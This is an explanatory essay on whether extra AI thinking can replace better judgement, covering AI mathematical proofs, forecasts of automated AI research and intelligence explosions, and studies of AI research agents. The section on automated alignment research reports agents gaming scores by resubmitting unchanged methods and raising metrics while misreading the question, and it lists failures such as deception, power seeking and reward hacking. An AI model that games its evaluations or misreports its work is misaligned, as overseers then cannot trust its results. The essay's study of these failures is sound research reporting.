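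Substituting more thinking for better thinking can produce a long, unreadable proof. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a supercomputer to show that every way of colouring the numbers from 1 to 7,825 in two colours leaves some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, all one colour. The 200-terabyte proof divides the possible colourings into a huge number of cases and rules out each one, but it gives almost no idea why the limit is 7,825.

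The Riemann proof doesn't seem to be of this kind. Searching through cases could not prove a statement about infinitely many zeros unless some idea first reduced it to finitely many cases, and Alpöge describes a definite strategy. Much of the length may also be due to the formalisation. Lean needs routine steps that a human author would leave out, and the library builds directly only on Mathlib, so Claude had to formalise any established theory that Mathlib lacks. Even if the Lean version is twenty times as long as ordinary prose, the prose would still fill about 20,000 pages. The mathematician Alessandro Masullo has been working on a separate possible proof, which runs to 940 pages and, by his own account, is far from ready.

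Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. If they can, much of the present proof consists of detours that a better mathematician would have avoided. Claude could take them because it writes quickly and the kernel accepts clumsy steps as well as elegant ones. More thinking would then have substituted for some of the judgement that makes a proof short, but not for the central idea.

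Other AI proofs have already improved people's understanding. OpenAI lists five papers that build on its model's disproof in May of Paul Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, including one that disproves another famous conjecture for real numbers. Leech and colleagues quote Francesco Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving the 7/8 result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. According to its write-up, the proof's main contribution is a way to make two existing methods work together. Mathematicians can use this approach on other problems.

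AI proofs can also be short. The invariant subspace problem concerns operators, which transform the points of a space as a rotation does. A rotation about an axis keeps every point of the axis on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Anthropic model constructed an operator that has none. Anthropic published the argument on December 2 in a five-page paper signed by Claude.

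## How forecasts of automated research count extra thinking

AI companies use their models for AI research as well as mathematics, and forecasters want to know how much faster AI will improve once models can do all of that research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that one leading company could then run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers on the chips it has today, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. How much this would speed up progress depends on the equation relating extra thinking to progress, and forecasters disagree about several of its terms.

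### The research production function

Most forecasters adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones, a co-author of *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, published in 1995. Let *A* be the level of technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let *R* be the amount of research labour. Then

growth rate of *A* = *δR*^λ / *A*^β,

where *δ* is a constant. The exponent λ represents the parallel penalty, the shortfall when doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. With λ = 1 there is no penalty. With λ = 0.75, doubling the researchers makes progress 1.68 times as fast, and with λ = 0.4 only 1.32 times. The exponent β represents how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29 percent unless more researchers make up for it.

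Because *R* is a single number, a forecaster has to decide how many ordinary researchers a faster researcher counts as, and how many a better one does.

### When AI research speeds itself up

Suppose AI systems do all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. When their software doubles in efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. That multiplies the rate of progress by 2^λ, but the next ideas are harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if *r* = λ/β is above 1. With λ = 0.4 and β = 0.3, each doubling takes 7 percent less time than the one before, so in theory an infinite number of doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first. With the two values swapped, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before.

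Forecasters can estimate *r* from history. While growth is steady, the gain from hiring more researchers offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research labour. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale (about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold), so *r* is 1.07. Tadepalli also collects central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

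Tadepalli's 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.45 to 2.52, mostly because sources differ by a factor of ten on how fast efficiency has been improving. The calculation also counts only staff as research labour, although companies gave their staff far more computing power over the same years. If some of the past gains came from that computing power, extra researchers without extra chips would achieve less than the estimate implies.

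Historical growth also shows only the ratio of λ to β. That ratio determines whether a steadily growing population of copies would accelerate progress, but the effect of a sudden jump in research labour depends on λ itself.

### Thirty copies, each thirty times faster

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes such a jump. In its scenario, an AI company replaces every employee with 30 digital copies that have the same skills and think 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. The copies have their own chips, and the supply of computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate.

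If we treat the whole 900-fold increase in labour as extra researchers, then with λ = 0.4 progress becomes 900^0.4, or about 15, times as fast. But the parallel penalty exists because people who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate, and one person who thinks faster avoids both problems. If the penalty applies only to the 30-fold increase in copies, and the 30-fold increase in speed counts in full, progress becomes 30 × 30^0.4, or about 117, times as fast.

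| λ | Penalty on all 900-fold labour | Penalty on the 30 copies only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 15 times faster | 117 times faster |
| 0.5 | 30 | 164 |
| 0.75 | 164 | 385 |

The value of λ is hard to interpret without knowing how the forecaster treats speed. A forecaster who sets λ at 0.5 and counts speed in full gets the same answer as one who sets it at 0.75 and ignores the difference between speed and numbers. In a discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a post examined below, one participant describes 0.4 as about the harshest penalty he has heard of and traces it to studies of software engineering. If 0.4 is right, the choice of how to count speed changes the forecast nearly eightfold.

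Making researchers faster can also change whether the feedback accelerates progress. Suppose λ is 0.4, so that the estimate of 0.83 for computer chess gives a β of about 0.48. Progress would then slow down if a company used every gain in efficiency to run more copies. If it could use the same gains to make its researchers faster, each doubling of their speed would double the rate of progress, while the growing difficulty would divide it by only 1.4, so progress would accelerate. Hardware limits how far a company can choose speed over copies, since extra copies are much cheaper.

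### Labour that has to wait for experiments

All the figures in the table assume that thinking is the only input. But AI researchers also have to train models to see whether their ideas work, and those experiments need chips and time. In economics, the *elasticity of substitution* measures how easily one input can replace another. At an elasticity of zero, extra labour is useless without more computing power. There is a ceiling on what extra labour can do only if the elasticity is below 1.

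Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight. If *L* is labour and *C* is computing power for experiments, each measured as a multiple of today's amount, research output is

2 / (1/*L* + 1/*C*).

With *C* fixed at 1, unlimited labour only doubles output. The arithmetic is the same as Amdahl's law for a job that is half serial. The next table shows what this kind of formula gives for the two λ = 0.4 results at different elasticities.

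| Elasticity | Labour input up 15-fold | Labour input up 117-fold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times the output | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.9 | 10.8 | No ceiling |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the choice about speed hardly matters, because experiments hold everything up. At 1 it changes the answer almost threefold.

In March 2024, Forethought asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about its scenario. Most named the running time of experiments as the main constraint, and one said that experiments already had to wait for chips. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from about 2 to 20 times. One thought ten years of normal progress would take four or five years, while another thought sixty years' worth would take three. A third expected much of the acceleration to fade, with the first three years' worth of progress taking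 less than four months but ten years' worth taking three or four years. If speed counts in full and the inputs have equal weight, speed-ups of 2 to 20 times correspond to elasticities between about 0.5 and 1.3.

The five agreed fairly well about the constraint but much less about how far good judgement could ease it. One estimated that better allocation of staff and chips would give a 5 percent speed-up, while another estimated 10 to 100 times. Estimates for running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible ranged from 5 percent to tenfold. These are guesses by a few people from the interviewers' own networks about a situation none of them had seen.

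Statistical estimates haven't narrowed the range much. Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimate the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, and that their results range from no substitution to easy substitution, depending on the assumptions. According to Chan and colleagues, the answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data imply that software research can't keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If a company has ten times more chips but its largest models also need ten times more, it can run no more experiments near full size than before.

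The evidence on whether small experiments predict results in large models is mixed. One of Forethought's interviewees observed that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings shape a model's answers, might not have improved OpenAI's early models GPT-1 and GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4. Researchers who had only the early models might therefore have discarded the method. But the transformer and several other ideas have kept working through enormous increases in scale, so small experiments must provide some information about large models. A company could also build and optimise smaller models, which would let it run many more experiments at close to full size, but it would lose some of the performance that comes from scale.

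### A limit on how many can work at once

With a fixed λ, each tenfold increase in researchers multiplies progress by the same factor, no matter how many there already are. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) relies on this while the effective number of researchers grows nearly ten-million-fold. It applies λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4 to technology as a whole and supposes that this number grows fivefold a year once AI systems contribute as much research as people. After ten years, technology would be about 50 times as advanced, equivalent to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. According to a note in the text, researchers might do the most divisible work first, so the penalty for adding researchers could get worse as their number grows.

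The note credits that point to Phil Trammell, now head of economics at Epoch AI, who has since built a model around it. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines a factory where robots make robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. The standard equation implies that enough engineers could.

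In Trammell's model, effective research labour is either the labour available or the amount that existing *parallelization technology* can put to use, whichever is smaller. This technology includes anything that helps people or agents divide work, share results and combine them, such as software for running agent teams or a simulator that lets engineers test many changes at once. For example, if a company's tools can keep 10,000 agents usefully busy, going from 1,000 agents to a million raises effective labour only tenfold. With λ = 0.4, progress becomes 2.5 times as fast, whereas the standard equation gives 16 times.

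The limit can rise, because researchers can work on better tools too. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard forecast holds. If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the supply of researchers, progress still accelerates without bound, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing continued acceleration. A historical *r* above 1 can't distinguish between these outcomes. Trammell thinks the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, history contains little evidence about the other limit.

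Trammell expects the limit to make a large one-time jump when AI agents take over from people, because copies are easier to coordinate. But present-day copies also share the same biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

To measure the limit, Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period. His example is making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Researchers would look for the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work, then see how far better coordination tools move it. But a larger group gets further in the same period and so meets harder ideas, which could look like a parallel penalty. Researchers could avoid this problem by timing how long each group takes to reach the same result. If ten agents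 need ten hours and a hundred agents need four, then ten times the labour made progress 2.5 times as fast, and λ is 0.4 over that range. If a thousand agents also need four hours, the group has reached Trammell's limit.

The earlier experiments with teams of agents suggest that the limit depends on the task and the tools, so a value measured on NanoGPT may not hold for designing a new kind of model.

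### Turning better thinking into extra copies

Automated researchers will also get better, but the equation has no separate term for quality. Tom Davidson, who works on these forecasts at Forethought, handles this by converting quality into copies. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above average is worth three average researchers, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Davidson assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the speed of progress by 1.5 again. Six standard deviations make progress about 11 times as fast, which in the equation is equivalent to having 729 times as many researchers.

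Davidson accepts that 729 average researchers could not replace one person of that ability, and that perhaps no number could. He argues that this error should roughly cancel out the model's other unrealistic assumption, that adding copies always helps by the same factor. If most of the 729 "copies" really represent improvements in quality, they don't get in one another's way, so it is reasonable to assume that their benefit doesn't shrink as more are added.

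That works only while the growth comes from quality. If a company uses its chips to run 729 actual copies, the first error disappears and the second remains, so the forecast progress is too fast. The conversion also uses one exchange rate for every problem. Suppose an average researcher has a 10 percent chance per year of finding an ordinary improvement, and a better one has a 27 percent chance. Three average researchers working independently match the better one. For a deeper idea, their chances might be one in a million and one in a thousand, so matching the better researcher would take about a thousand average researchers, and a rate measured on everyday work would be far too low.

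Nobody knows how much research speeds up when the quality of thinking improves, even on average. Davidson's central assumption was that training with ten times as much effective compute makes automated researchers good enough to speed up progress fourfold. When he checked this against a survey of researchers at AI companies, he got a 2.2-fold speed-up. After three tenfold increases in effective compute, the first figure gives a 64-fold speed-up and the second about 11-fold.

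### Tasks that copies can't do

Tadepalli objects more directly to the single number *R*. The standard equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency* is how much work a chip supplies on those tasks. Running more copies doesn't help with tasks that AI can't yet do, so people have to do them.

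If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks and their elasticity of substitution is *σ*, then even unlimited AI labour raises research output to at most

(1 − *α*)^(−1/(1 − *σ*))

times what the human researchers could do alone. With 90 percent of tasks automated and no substitution between tasks, that is ten times, as Amdahl's law would give. At Tadepalli's preferred elasticity of 0.61, it is about 370 times. The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so research can keep accelerating only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. In simulations that varied the uncertain inputs, both did in 49 percent of cases. Efficiency was usually the slower of the two.

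In the economist Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the speed-up in any field similarly depends on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Growth can also be very fast without exploding. In most simulations in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), AI does 99 percent of AI research by the early to mid-2030s, while software improves rapidly but more slowly than exponentially.

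Dividing research into tasks allows for a ceiling, but it leaves open whether more thinking can substitute for better thinking within each task. Tadepalli still treats doing a task brilliantly as equivalent to doing it adequately at lower cost. He also estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which rank tasks by how long an expert takes. In his estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. Ranked by time, spotting in ten minutes that a whole research programme is misguided counts as easy, though it may be one of the last things AI learns to do.

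### Research taste as a separate quantity

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) represents better thinking as *research taste*, which it separates from coding and defines as skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. In the model, coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste multiplies the value of each one. The forecasters expect that if AI research sets off an intelligence explosion, improvements in taste will be the main cause, because better coding helps less and less once a shortage of chips limits experiments.

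In the original model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile had 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher. Under the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5, no number of median researchers could match that, because unlimited labour only doubles the number of experiments. If computing power were no constraint and λ were 0.5, about 14 times as many median researchers would be enough. So whether more researchers can make up for the same difference in taste depends on how well labour can replace experiments. The forecasters are very unsure about that. Their 90 percent range for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2 to about 200 times.

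Forecasting also requires a guess about how taste continues beyond the human range. The model assumes that taste grows exponentially with distance above the median, up to some limit. An AI three times as far above the median as the best human in a thousand would then get 3.7³, or about 51, times as much from each experiment as someone at the median. The only direct support for the exponential shape is a survey about differences among people, which had twelve responses. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that noisy results put an upper limit on skill at choosing experiments, and another said that near-perfect choices wouldn't be much better than those competent researchers already make.

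The model probably also undervalues taste because it averages taste over all the researchers. One person with 3.7 times the median taste, among 999 at the median, raises the company's taste by 0.3 percent. In a real company, that person might choose the direction for everyone else.

### The slow corporation

Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland try to avoid most of these guesses in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. They ask readers to imagine three companies, each with 10 million chip-years of computing power to use in the time it has.

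| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, as in a fast-growing AI company | Level of the world's 100 best |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers do fifty years of thinking in each calendar year. Working around the clock accounts for about a factor of three of that speed. Greenblatt and Lifland expect that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. AutomatedCorp's advantage over NormalCorp is about as large as NormalCorp's over SlowCorp, so they infer that AutomatedCorp should be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about twenty times. Because extra researchers working in parallel add less as staff grows, they increase staff fivefold from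 SlowCorp to NormalCorp and fiftyfold from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp. With exponents of 0.7 for the first increase and 0.3 for the second, each is worth a little over threefold.

The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts. That assumption fails when the formula's elasticity is 0.5. Leaving quality aside, NormalCorp has about 154 times as much effective labour as SlowCorp and would achieve 78 times as much. AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much effective labour as NormalCorp but would achieve only twice as much. Someone who believes experiments are a severe bottleneck can therefore agree that SlowCorp would achieve far less than NormalCorp and still expect little gain from AutomatedCorp.

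Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection, comparing it to growing wheat, where a farmer with a hundredth of the water loses most of the crop but one with a hundred times more gains little. They reply that AI research would have to be exactly at the point where extra labour stops helping, which would be a strange coincidence. Computing power per company has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without research passing that point. To aliens who thought fifty times more slowly than we do, our research companies would be AutomatedCorp, and the aliens would have been wrong to expect little from them.

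One commenter replies that the relevant input is the number of experiments near full scale, which didn't grow ten-million-fold, because full scale grew too. Another points out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher, while today's methods were developed for a very different ratio. A company that had always worked under SlowCorp's conditions would have automated more of its experiments and done much better, so imagining SlowCorp in today's world exaggerates the value of labour.

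An AI company could settle part of this by varying the labour on real projects while holding the chips fixed. With a tenth of the usual labour, a team would achieve 18 percent as much at an elasticity of 0.5 and 32 percent as much at an elasticity of 1. With ten times the usual labour, it would achieve 1.8 times as much at 0.5 and 3.2 times as much at 1. With AI agents, a company can now multiply a team's labour by ten overnight without changing its quality, which no company could do until recently.

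## What automated research has shown so far

Several groups have tested AI agents on research problems. The agents do very well when a program can score each idea soon after they try it. There is less evidence on how well they judge which ideas are worth trying, and that evidence conflicts.

### Research with a score to raise

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, set agents to work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They chose ten kinds of misbehaviour that public tests already measure:

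- sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief
- deception
- hallucination, or making claims that a source doesn't support
- hiding uncertainty
- social bias
- violating privacy
- seeking power
- obeying harmful requests wrapped in a trick prompt, known as jailbreaks
- obeying instructions hidden in a document
- reward hacking, or scoring well on a task without doing what the user wanted

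The agents had to correct failures in small models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed training methods and applied each one to the small model for about half an hour on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the results on three to five tests, and the agents shared their scores and code. They were not allowed to train the small model on a stronger model's answers, and the researchers disqualified any method that clearly damaged the small model's general abilities.

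The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score each method closed. The share closed by the best methods ranged from 26 percent for sycophancy to 96 percent for reward hacking. These methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, taking up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For jailbreaks, the agents' method closed 67 percent of the gap and the best human idea closed 10 percent. For sycophancy, the figures were 26 percent and 12 percent.

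The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. If their attempts were spread evenly over the full 48 hours, they had made about 20 by then, compared with about four human ideas per failure. These results don't show whether a typical agent idea was better than a typical human one.

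But the attempts were cheap. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, so running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 one person earned for eight hours at the study's rate. Training with each of the study's 1,601 methods took half an hour of chip time, or about 800 hours in total.

Most of the attempts refined known techniques. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods used the same basic approach from a 2023 paper. Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their results. In two further runs, agents could submit a method only if another model judged it novel enough. These agents scored as well as before or better, but in open-ended audits the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

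*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which agents had to work out how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as one trained on the true answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, nine agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

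A test more relevant to self-improvement used Claude Sonnet 5 to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's own full training. A weaker model can thus improve a stronger one when it has a score to work from. However, Sonnet was optimising for that audit, while Anthropic's training also had to produce a good product.

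### When the score misses the point

A noisy score can rise even when the method has not improved. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4 percent of their agents' attempts, and in two-thirds of those cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from an attempt in which they had found cheating.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, in which agents often raised the score while misunderstanding the question it was meant to help answer. Each run produced a couple of hundred code submissions full of jargon, and researchers who read through them often formed wrong impressions. People can therefore use up much of the time they save checking the agents' work.

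*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that such mistakes could convince researchers that a dangerous AI system is safe, even if no agent is trying to mislead them. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to research that people find hard to judge.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research taste, which includes choosing which experiment to run next, separately from coding. The model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent carries out the work for every model. The test has eight open-ended AI research problems, each with a limit of 40 hours on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline.

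The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it matched the experts' scores with about 43 percent as much computing power for experiments. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts' did. This result directly measures how far better thinking can replace experiments, whereas the forecasts in the previous section mostly relied on guesses.

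The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores have not accelerated. Both can be true if later experiments in a run add little. Suppose the score rises by one point each time the computing power doubles. A model that finishes one point ahead of the expert could have matched the expert with half the computing power, and one that finishes three points ahead could have done so with an eighth. The three-month doubling may therefore correspond to modest gains in results.

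### Judging research proposals

Sherburn's problems were chosen in advance, but a research director has to decide which problems are worth the computing power. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a skill closer to this, judging proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing it with one other person.

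The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other and was strongly confident in both ratings. A model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred, so guessing would score 50 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would score 77 percent. The 19 models they tested scored between about 41 and 60 percent.

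Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, but only about two standard errors above chance. If all 19 had been guessing independently, at least one would have scored that high more than a third of the time. Fable's result may have been more than luck, because its score rose from 48 percent with little reasoning to 60 percent with the most. Of the five models tested at different lengths of reasoning, only Fable improved both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a time. For the other four, more thinking did not reliably make up for the judgement they lacked.

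Newer models have not done better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that when Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and one below it. With 92 pairs, a score a few points below 50 percent may be noise. A much lower score would mean that the model consistently preferred something the researchers disliked, such as the proposals' fit to the question. Each proposal answers a question about AI safety, and the researchers were told not to focus on how well it did so. The models had the same instructions but often judged by fit anyway. Hiding the question improved their scores by 17 percentage points on 18 pairs of proposals that answered the same question.

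### Whether the labels measure judgement

Nobody carried out the proposals in TASTE, so each answer treated as correct is only one researcher's opinion. Before discussion, the researchers agreed 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement reached 68 percent for strongly confident judgements, and it rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals with a large difference in score. This filtering removes careless judgements, but it can't remove a mistaken preference that most of the researchers share.

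A reader in the *TASTE* discussion forum calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and pointed out that Fable used few tokens and could not search the web. The researchers and Fable may both have had too little time to form a considered opinion. If a model disagrees with a ten-minute judgement, it may have poor taste, or it may be right about something the researcher missed.

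Other tests don't rely on quick opinions but have their own problems. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the research literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published work but did much worse at matching its concrete approaches. However, this measure would count a brilliant idea as a failure if nobody else had it.

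*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' research plans with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions, which fits the results of both TasteVal and TASTE. Models now seem good at working out how to answer a question, but there is little evidence yet that they are as good at deciding which questions to ask.

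### The pace of progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tries to measure how much AI speeds up a whole company, which individual tests can't do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

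METR's main public measure is an index that combines many benchmarks, including results for unreleased models. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

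METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in the improvement of Anthropic's models. It roughly guesses that AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, without AI's help the models would still be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast as models without long reasoning. METR's earlier period includes months before Anthropic had any reasoning models, so some of the acceleration may come from the switch to reasoning models.

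*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further over the next year. But readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

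Anthropic's own calculations provide some support. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.

### How much extra labour a doubling implies

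Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must have increased the research labour at Anthropic far more than twofold. AI capability depends on both algorithms and training compute, and training compute has not grown faster than before. To double the overall pace, algorithms would therefore have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times after allowing for uncertainty about AI's share. Better algorithms also require experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also makes new ideas harder to find sooner, which brings the estimate to about 10 times.

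Cotra compares this to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved the same result no matter how many people it hired. If that is right, AI has already contributed more than extra human researchers could.

The squaring step depends on how easily labour can replace experiments. In the earlier formula with an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double the rate of algorithmic progress, so a speed-up of 2.5 times would be impossible. Either experiments are less of a bottleneck than that elasticity implies, or AI has also helped Anthropic choose better experiments. The second explanation would count as better thinking, and TasteVal makes it plausible.

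Anthropic's staff say AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate but may not support it strongly. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report from Anthropic and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people are poor at judging how much AI speeds them up. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. By early 2026, METR (2026) thought developers were probably benefiting from AI, but it couldn't measure how much because too many had declined to take part on the study's terms.

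### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's figures on its own work look more dramatic than METR's. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) describes an October securities filing in which the company said that its engineers were each contributing more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

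Code output rose 45-fold, while METR estimates that the rate of progress in models doubled over roughly the same period. On these figures, each doubling of code went with only a 13 percent faster rate of progress. One reason is that engineers also have to decide what to build and wait for experiments.

But Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this can't be the whole explanation. By Amdahl's law, engineers who used to spend half their time coding could complete at most twice as many projects, even if coding became instant. If every project needed a fixed amount of code, they would write at most twice as much. A 45-fold increase means they must be using much more code for each unit of other work. Some of it replaces work they used to do in other ways, and some is for tools and tests that would not have been worth writing before. One reader of Kwa's post suggests that easier coding may let a company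 test more product ideas without finding good ones any more often.

Scientists in other fields report a similar change. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 42-hour week, that would leave time for about 20 percent more work. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

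AI can help even when it lengthens the backlog of untested hypotheses, because scientists with more hypotheses can choose the best ones to test. How much they gain depends on how well they can choose. A laboratory that picks its ten experiments at random gains nothing from having 1,000 hypotheses instead of 100.

### What forecasters conclude

METR's results surprised some forecasters. Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended Anthropic's figures on the share of research that Claude leads. If that trend continues, Claude would lead most of Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

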